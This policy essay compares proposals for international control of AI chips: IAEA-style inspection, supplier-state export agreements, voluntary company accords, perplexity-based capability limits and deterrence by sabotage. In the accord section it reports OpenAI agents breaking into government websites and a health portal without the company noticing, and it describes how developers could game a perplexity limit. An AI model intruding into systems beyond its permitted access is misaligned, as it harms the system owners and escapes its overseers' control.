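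Routine inspection is mostly accounting. The state reports what it holds, and inspectors check the books against the material, using seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The basic sum is:

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The same calculation works for chips. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and sends 500 to be destroyed. If inspectors then count 11,300, 200 are unaccounted for. Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they are whole objects with serial numbers, whereas a plant that processes tonnes of uranium or plutonium always has some measurement error.

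If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes it to the Board. The Board can demand that the state fix the breach, cut off the agency's assistance and suspend the state's privileges as a member. It also reports non-compliance to the Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

### Three inspection models compared

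Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare the IAEA with two other models. One is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles and inspected each other. The other is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the Chemical Weapons Convention created in 1997.

| Model | Who inspects | Inspectors | Workload |
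|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Each side inspects the other | Up to 30 living beside one factory on each side | Continuous watch at the factory gate, plus up to 185 short-notice visits by each side over 13 years |
| OPCW | International staff | About 100 | About 240 visits to chemical plants in a normal year |
| IAEA | International staff | A few hundred | About 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities |

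Inspections under the INF Treaty are a good model for monitoring chip factories. For 13 years, American inspectors watched every truck that left a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk plant could still make a permitted missile that resembled the banned one, so the inspectors had to tell the two apart. Inspectors at a packaging plant that makes both AI chips and other processors would face a similar problem, and there are few enough of these plants to station people at each.

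Inspecting data centres looks more like the IAEA's work, provided that the agency ignores small ones. The roughly 20 million AI chips that existed in late 2025 could fill at most 2,000 sites of 10,000 or more chips, which is not many more sites than the IAEA already covers. With MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, there could be up to 1.25 million sites, and no existing inspectorate is close to that scale. The real number would be much lower, because most chips are in large clusters.

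The OPCW has the strongest inspection right on paper. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no state requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request them when a great power backs the suspected state.

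Under the proposal, a new organisation could raise an alarm without relying on a government to be brave enough to do so. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any information companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member asked. An anomaly in computing activity could automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

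The organisation would involve industry much as the OPCW does, and its network would borrow from that of the nuclear test-ban monitoring body, which has a planned total of 337 facilities. That body is an encouraging precedent because its sensors detected North Korea's nuclear tests even though the test-ban treaty has never come into force. But those sensors can work from outside a suspected country's territory, whereas chip inspectors eventually have to enter the building. If inspections were triggered automatically, nobody would need to make an accusation, but the host country could still refuse entry and accept the consequences.

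Staffing would be a problem too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years. An agency could pay more, though. The IAEA's whole safeguards budget is roughly €150 million a year, about the launch price of 5,000 H100s, so even a much better-paid inspectorate would cost little compared with the industry it monitored.

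### What the lawyers propose

International lawyers have begun arguing for binding rules. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that warnings from technology companies' own leaders justify urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh was formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, so international rules have some support in the American legal establishment even though the present administration rejects them.

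Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, want to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and hold that such constraints can be verified, reported on and independently audited. This would regulate conduct, which is closer to the leaders' call than to a quota on chips. An audit can catch a declared developer who breaks the rules, but not a developer the auditors don't know about. A register of chips would help fill that gap by showing who has enough of them to train a frontier model.

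### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Nuclear weapons and frontier AI both depend on scarce inputs that few countries can make. Enriching uranium and fabricating AI chips each require large, specialised plants. Inspectors can count these inputs, and honest users want them for peaceful purposes, so an agency has something to offer those users.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI has more legitimate uses than the nerve agent sarin. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Nuclear material is a fairer comparison because it also has peaceful uses, but inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. A chip is physically the same whether it is training a permitted model or a forbidden one. Uranium also leaves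 traces that inspectors can pick up on a cloth long afterwards, while a finished calculation leaves no comparable residue.

The number of chips that would be dangerous also changes over time. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and designs its inspections to notice if that much goes missing. The equivalent for chips depends on the size of the forbidden training run. To reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, with chips running at 40% of their top speed, a violator would need about 2,900 H100s. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, about 320 would be enough two years later. The OPCW still works largely with inspection rules from 1997. A chip agency would have to keep rewriting its rules, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

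The most serious difference is in who must accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept inspections, though they have volunteered some civilian sites. The IAEA earned its reputation mostly by inspecting countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons, while a chip agency's main job would be to inspect the countries that lead in AI. An agency that gave the United States and China the same exemption would have no right to inspect about four-fifths of the AI compute sold since 2022.

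## The case for control by the states that make the chips

Leaving control to the states that supply the chips is attractive because they can stop selling to a country without needing permission to inspect it. Those states are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, and Japan, which makes many of the chemicals and machines that chip factories use. If the five agreed on terms of sale, they could impose them on every other country without a UN vote or China's agreement.

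Refusing to sell chips and chipmaking machines has worked fairly well so far. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that China has been unable to buy ASML's most advanced machines since 2019. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020, and Huawei's output still falls far short of Nvidia's. China is also harder to hold back than most countries, since it has more money and engineers than almost any other country the suppliers might want to exclude.

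### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes using this power to offer countries advanced chips only if they accept safeguards on frontier AI (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). An International AI Agency would write the safeguards, monitor companies and data centres, and help members share the benefits of AI. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

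The model for this approach is Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards cover the material. Exporters have no inspectors of their own and rely on the IAEA's, while their power to withhold supplies strengthens the agency, which has little to withhold itself. Belfield wants the same division of labour for chips.

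Suppose Brazil wanted 50,000 advanced chips. Its government would first need laws that make developers report large training runs in advance, assess the risks, protect their models from theft and give independent testers access. The agency would check that Brazilian companies followed those laws. If they did, any supplier could sell to Brazil. Otherwise, all suppliers would have to refuse, though Brazil could fix the problem and ask for another assessment.

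The Agreement would not limit the total number of chips in the world. A compliant country could buy as many as it could afford, so the scheme would slow AI only as much as the safeguards did. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt frontier training, would presumably find it much too weak. Industry would also be much easier to persuade. Belfield and colleagues estimated in earlier work that the chips in question are less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so the scheme would hardly affect makers of phones and cars.

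Belfield expects the threat of refusal to remain effective because chips go out of date. A country that lost its certificate would keep the chips it had, but if the world's stock doubled every nine months, that country's share would fall by three quarters in eighteen months. That would be a severe penalty for a company trying to compete at the frontier. It would offer less protection against catastrophe, because the old chips would still work and better algorithms would let the country train a more capable model on them each year.

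Belfield thinks the supplier states now cooperate with American export controls because they worry about China and value their alliance with the United States. Later they might have a reason of their own to control chip sales. A government that regulates its AI companies will not want a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven, to undercut them with looser rules, and will see no point in selling chips to one.

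Belfield would like every leading AI state, including China, to join the agency, but thinks an agency of American allies is more likely, given the hostility over export controls and the fear of Chinese spying. Belfield defends an agency without China on the grounds that the existing controls already shut China out with no stated way back, while the Agreement would offer one. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Washington now licenses some sales to China. China would also have to accept the verdict of an agency run by its rivals, which is the problem that the UN's supporters want to avoid.

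### What earlier supplier groups could do

Governments have run groups like this since the start of the Cold War. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted exports of Western technology to the Soviet bloc. It was replaced by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser system for arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

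| Group | Members | Who decides on a sale | Legally binding? | What one member can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | 17 | All members, for any exception to the embargo | No | Another member's sale, or a change to the list of controlled goods |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42, including Russia but not China or Taiwan | The exporting government | No | A change to the list |
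| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | 48, including the United States, Russia and China | The exporting government, under shared guidelines | No | A change to the guidelines, or a new member |

All three groups work by consensus and rely on each government to write the controls into its own law. Disagreement over an exception in CoCom blocked the sale, whereas Wassenaar can't add a control unless every member agrees. Russia has held up new controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and others have responded by adopting matching controls outside the group. A chip agreement would have to revise its list of controlled chips almost every year, so giving each member a veto over revisions would be a serious mistake.

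CoCom's strictness did not prevent cheating. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. The companies had described the equipment to their own governments as something simpler. CoCom had no power to punish anybody, but the US Congress eventually barred the two firms' products from the American market.

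Members of the other two groups can defect openly. A Wassenaar member that sells dual-use goods after another member has refused a similar sale only has to report the sale. China built two more reactors for Pakistan after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, although the group's guidelines rule out such sales to countries that don't accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. China said that an older contract covered the reactors. The United States disagreed, but the other members had no way to stop the work.

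Chip suppliers should find it easier than nuclear suppliers to maintain joint controls. Belfield notes that each product on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A single defector would also have trouble supplying a complete product. If the Netherlands sold EUV machines to an excluded country, that country would still need years to build a factory around them. Memory is more worrying because China already makes some processors, so a South Korean firm that sold it high-bandwidth memory would relieve one of its tightest shortages.

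### The American attempt to allocate the world's chips

Only the United States has tried to set worldwide quotas for AI chips. The Biden administration did so in its last days, in January 2025, when it issued the AI Diffusion Framework. The United States could act alone because its export law covers chips made abroad with American technology, including TSMC's output as well as Nvidia's designs. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the framework's three tiers of countries.

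| Tier | Countries | Imports of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain | No limit |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | 49,901 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, plus small orders |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under American arms embargoes | None, in practice |

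The country cap was worth about $1.25 billion. By May 2026 the largest data centre held about fifteen times what a tier 2 country could have imported under the cap in three years. A buyer could also order up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a license, and those did not count towards the cap. According to CSIS, the purpose was to keep tier 2 at least a generation behind the frontier and to leave fewer spare chips for smugglers to send to China.

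Trusted companies could exceed the caps, on terms that depended on where they were based. A company headquartered in tier 1 could get a universal authorisation to build data centres in many countries if it kept at least 75% of its AI compute in tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in America. The universal authorisation came with 19 requirements, including staff vetting and rules for disposing of old chips. A tier 2 company could build up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. It needed approval from four American departments and had to show that it was cutting its supply chain's ties to China.

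This resembles Belfield's bargain, since a buyer got more chips by accepting more security. But a country had no clear way to move up to tier 1. Poland and the Baltic states were placed in tier 2 despite being loyal NATO members, and CSIS could only infer the reasons from the list. The White House offered to double a country's cap if its government aligned its technology controls with American ones, but the country would have stayed in the same tier.

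CSIS warned that tier 2 countries would resist the rules. Some might build a modest AI industry that relied on neither the United States nor China. Others might turn to models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, because the rules restricted the export of other advanced models. Malaysia had the most to lose because it planned to expand its data centre capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. American firms had money at stake there too. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion and would probably have exceeded the 7% ceiling.

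The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rules would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Trump was touring the Gulf that week to announce AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in tier 2.

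The caps were therefore never really tested, and their failure isn't evidence that worldwide allocation can't work. The Framework didn't depend on any other state's agreement, so the next president could drop it without breaking a promise to anyone. Its failure is good evidence that allocation by one government is fragile.

### Bilateral deals and Pax Silica

Since the quotas ended, the United States has relied on licenses and bargains with individual countries rather than a general formula. In November 2025, for instance, it allowed one company in the United Arab Emirates and another in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. By CSIS's conversion rate, each company's allowance is about 130,000 H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times the old cap for a whole country.

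Washington has also organised the suppliers for a different purpose, which is to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It leads Pax Silica, launched in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by another Washington think tank, lists seven founders: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It counts 25 signatories by August 2026, although 26 countries and the European Union appear to have signed by then. The later members include India, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and several Latin American countries.

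Taiwan, the most important chipmaker, has only observer status in Pax Silica and has not signed its founding declaration. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, complained in January that the membership criteria were unclear and the commitments vague. Germany and the Netherlands have joined since then, but the complaint about vague commitments still looks fair. The European Commission describes the declaration as a political statement with no legal force, according to Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*.

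Ten members went a little further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which China's foreign ministry objected to. They will set up five working groups, including one on protecting sensitive technology (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026). The declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). A chip limit would need both Taiwan and the Netherlands, and neither is among the ten signatories.

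A more basic difficulty is that the suppliers have so far organised themselves to sell chips, and Pax Silica's leaders want more AI, faster. *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, as saying in June that "there's no ceiling to technology". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a companion statement the same month, favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A supporter of the Secure Chips Agreement could reply that habits of cooperation can outlast their original purpose. Some of the machinery might also be useful. The State Department has proposed up to $50 million for a system to verify sensitive cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama, and chip inspectors would want something similar.

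### Whether exclusion would persuade others to join

Critics say a suppliers' club serves its members' businesses, whatever it says about safety. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeats the foreign ministry's complaint about exclusive circles and accuses the signatories of blockading the supply chain. Tao cites a Euronews report in which France makes a similar complaint, calling Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe".

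The members' behaviour gives the critics some support. The Dutch trade minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, but the main purpose of the trip was to lobby against a bill that would restrict ASML's sales to China. Gore-Langton reports that the older machines at issue bring in about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and that the Dutch cabinet hoped to win over Congress by looking like a reliable partner. A government can reasonably defend its most valuable company, but it would be tempted to do the same whenever the agreement required it to refuse a large order.

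Supporters reply that the bargain depends on exclusion, because no country would have a reason to accept safeguards if every country could buy chips on the same terms. Belfield argues that once such an agreement exists, even governments that disliked it at first will join to keep their access to chips.

One encouraging case is G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which sold its stakes in Chinese firms and began removing Huawei equipment under American pressure. It then won a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in April 2024 and, later, licenses for Nvidia's best chips. So the prospect of chips did lead a rich and ambitious buyer to distance itself from China. But nobody has yet tried to trade chips for limits on dangerous training runs, which would be a bigger concession for the buyer.

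The nuclear precedent shows how commerce can weaken the incentive to join. For decades India could buy almost no foreign reactors or fuel because it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it after the United States pressed for the change. India separated its civilian and military plants and put the civilian ones under safeguards, but kept its weapons. Other holdouts could conclude that they don't have to join if suppliers want their business enough. A chip agreement would face this problem early, because the countries that can afford hundreds of thousands of chips are the ones suppliers would most like to exempt.

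Excluded countries can also retaliate. When China blocked exports of Nexperia's simple, cheap chips in 2025, carmakers around the world ran short of them within weeks. The threat of exclusion would therefore work best on countries that need chips and have little to withhold in return, such as the Gulf states, and worst on China.

Belfield accepts that the Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could seem to divide unfairly those allowed to have a dangerous technology from those who are not. The best answer would be a published standard that any country could meet, with the agency, not the sellers, judging who had met it. The United States would have to meet the same standard. If it failed, Taiwan would be responsible for cutting off chip supplies to American companies, even though Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence.

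## The case against a binding agency

The current US government would refuse to sign an agreement that let Taiwan cut off American companies' chips, because it objects in principle to binding international control of AI. Some people who take AI's dangers much more seriously than President Trump does also think an agency is the wrong remedy.

### Why the leading country might refuse

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his government opposed every effort to set up a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026). He compared people who fear AI to people who warn about climate change, which he wrongly calls a hoax, though he added that "we have to be careful". He also told delegates that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*,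 2026).

Four days later, just after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump rejected closer cooperation with China. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On 29 September he said governing AI jointly with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He apparently wanted to go little further than the dialogue and incident channel he had just agreed with Xi.

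There is a stronger argument behind these remarks. Whoever is furthest above a limit gives up the most, and the leader has the most to lose if somebody cheats. The results below, for some simple agreements, treat the American and Chinese shares of the AI compute sold since 2022 as 72 and 10 units.

| Agreement | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 72 | 10 | 7.2 to 1 |
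| Both halve their compute | 36 | 5 | 7.2 to 1 |
| Both promise to halve it, but China cheats | 36 | 10 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Both promise to halve it, but the United States cheats | 72 | 5 | 14.4 to 1 |
| Both accept a ceiling of 10 | 10 | 10 | None |

Even if both sides comply with a halving, the United States gives up 36 units and China only 5. Chinese cheating would cut the American advantage in half, and a uniform ceiling would eliminate it. China has a similar fear, since American cheating would double that advantage.

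Cheating is probably easier in a closed society. Investors, journalists or employees could expose an American AI company that cheated, and a secret Chinese project would have fewer of them to worry about. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention after the United States had given up its own biological weapons. It then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments learned its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. But that convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet case is much stronger evidence against unverified promises than against an agency that could count chips.

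Leading powers have accepted limits before. In 1922 the United States could have outbuilt every other navy, yet it signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty restrained an expensive naval arms race for more than a decade, but Japan resented its smaller share and left at the end of 1936. A leading power can get terms that protect its position, but the other parties may not accept them indefinitely.

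Trump's claim to be "leading by a lot" helps his argument less than he thinks, because a country with a large lead can slow down a little without being overtaken. The risk is greater if the lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate for models, because a country that slowed alone would soon be overtaken. That is a good objection to a unilateral slowdown, but it is also the main reason for wanting a binding agreement, which would slow the country behind it too.

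The deeper disagreement is about what the winner of the race would get. Building very advanced AI first could bring enormous wealth and military power, which a treaty might forfeit, but only if people can keep the AI under control. Several heads of the companies whose lead Trump wants to protect take seriously the possibility that people can't. Trump rejected a slowdown in mid-September, two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had asked the industry for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He and his allies regard such warnings as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The executives may well have selfish motives, but that doesn't reduce the danger.

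### The White House accord

Trump would rather have the companies police themselves. On 29 September he signed a two-page voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI. It has four layers, which Mascellino (2026) lists in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
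- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Self-regulation has advantages. Companies know their models better than any government does, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports Trump's argument that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models". A company can also change its rules in a week, while a treaty may take years. Very few companies have to agree, too. The five developers that signed the accord together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia designed the chips that provide most of the AI compute in use. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for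 the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered.

Companies sometimes hold back without being forced. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Altman said that pacing sometimes means not training a model at all.

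But the accord is a very weak substitute for an agency. The companies and their auditors set the rules, check compliance and rule on breaches, and nobody has the power to punish. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Trump called the commitments "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over them, but he gave it no defined powers. Duball noted that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse. The omission matters because the commission can sometimes penalise companies for breaking public promises.

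The accord also sets no limits. A company could follow all four layers while doubling its stock of chips every few months. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the signatories were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised to.

The companies' record before September gives little reason to rely on internal checks. OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing, and researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions. Görgen also reports that OpenAI learned in August that an agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. External auditors might catch more of this, but they would depend on the companies for access, and a company could ignore their findings without any official penalty.

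Competition makes it harder for even a sincere company to slow down. If Anthropic stopped training new models for six months, OpenAI, which has more compute, would presumably take many of its customers, and the world would be hardly any safer. This is why the executives ask for a coordinated slowdown rather than slowing down alone. A voluntary agreement could coordinate the companies for a while, but any member could leave when it fell behind, and no Chinese developer signed this one. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also break American antitrust law.

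The signatories seem to know the accord is incomplete. They acknowledge in its text that governments may later turn the steps into law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are separately planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Görgen says they want to launch by early 2027. It could give the three companies common rules, including on reporting incidents, but it would have no authority over companies that didn't join.

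### A limit the companies could measure

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to a real limit on 30 November. AI companies would agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to the report, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

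The yardstick they suggested, which The Next Web credits to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability, p, that it gave to each piece that actually came next. For a passage of n pieces:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Since lower scores mean better prediction, a limit would presumably bar companies from going below a certain score on an agreed set of texts.

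A perplexity limit, unlike a fixed limit on compute, would not loosen as algorithms improved, because it would apply to the finished model's performance, however efficiently the developer trained it.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which Anthropic published. He gives Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offers to collaborate. But he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

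Gaming the score could be easy. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8 scores 1.25 on that word. Its engineers could flatten its predictions to lower that probability to 0.5, which would worsen the score to 2. The model would still rank the same word first, so a user who always received the top-ranked word would notice no difference. Testers could check for this trick, but a company with billions of dollars at stake would look for other tricks.

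The point about reinforcement learning is at least as serious. Rewarding a model for writing working software can make it a much better programmer without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit would therefore focus on reinforcement learning, and its models could become more dangerous without any change in their scores.

Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris and colleagues found that even a small version of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, predicted text better than people did. By this measure, AI passed humans years before it could do most office work.

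A chip count is a much cruder guide to what a model can do than a perplexity limit, but no company can make 10,000 chips look like 5,000 by changing a setting. A perplexity limit might be useful alongside a chip count if an independent body ran the tests and judged the safeguards. That body would need access to every frontier model and the power to refuse approval, which is much of what supporters of an agency are asking for.

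### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) offers a way to restrain governments that will never trust one another. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI at the time. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", each state holds back because its rivals could wreck its most dangerous AI projects. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because the other could destroy it in return.

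The argument is that a state close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals, because it might dominate them if its project succeeded, or release an AI that nobody could control if it failed. The rivals would therefore try to stop the project, first with spies and covert tampering, then with cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort with missiles. A government that expected this would not start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in roughly this position.

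Deterrence would avoid some of the worst problems of a treaty. It needs no signature, no member can veto it, and a state can't escape it by withdrawing, because its rivals could still attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also track AI chips to keep them from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and would make deterrence between the great powers more stable by building data centres away from cities and perhaps allowing inspections.

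The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND. States deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, and everybody can see when such an attack has happened. Deterring AI development would mean threatening to attack the research, and somebody would have to judge when it had gone too far.

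Rivals may have little time to stop a dangerous training run. Running at 40% of top speed, the largest data centre of May 2026 could complete a run 100 times the EU's threshold in about 38 days. Within that time, rivals would have to discover the run, decide it was dangerous and stop it, although the building might look the same from outside as it does when serving customers. Arnold (2025) describes this difficulty in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Spies inside the company could help, but a government that guessed wrong would either miss the project it feared or attack a harmless one.

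Sabotage may also delay an AI project only briefly. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so they can resume after an interruption if enough chips survive. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. Attacks that physically destroy a project's chips are the most likely to stop it for years, but they are also the ones a government would be most afraid to launch against a nuclear power. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas could start a war that killed far more people than any previous AI accident. American leaders know this, so they might not believe a threat to launch one.

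Most countries couldn't make such a threat. Kenya and Norway, for example, have no realistic way to disable an American or Chinese project, and would have to hope that one great power restrained the other. Deterrence might fail even between the great powers if they advanced at the same pace. Neither would have the clearest reason to attack, which is seeing the other pull ahead, even though both could be getting closer to an AI they couldn't control.

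Inspections would reduce some of these dangers. A government that knew how many chips its rival had, and where, would be less likely to attack out of mistaken fear. It would also know better what to disable if the rival did break the agreement.

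## The case that chip limits favour those who already have chips

Trump objects that a limit would take too much from the leading country, but many people in countries with few chips fear that the leading countries would build what they wanted and then stop everybody else. No government has yet had to vote on a chip treaty, so the best guide to how governments would vote is what they say about AI governance in general and about American export controls.

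Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025 that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. The group's leaders asked for AI governance that meets the needs of the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). A year later in Shanghai, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

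China complains mostly about American export controls. In July 2026, US senators were preparing to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu was objecting to rules that target China, so the statement is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a limit it helped write.

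Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run, have a similar worry about large companies. In the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023), which Mozilla organised, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and hundreds of others warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. Some proposals for chip limits would create problems for these developers. Belfield's safeguards, for instance, require companies to protect their models from theft, which makes no sense for a model that its developer gives away. Small companies would also struggle with MIRI's reporting rules, since a developer with 20 staff would face much the same paperwork as one with 5,000.

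### How computing power is divided

The United States has most of the world's AI compute on every measure, but China's share depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute sold since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of large AI clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% | Epoch AI |

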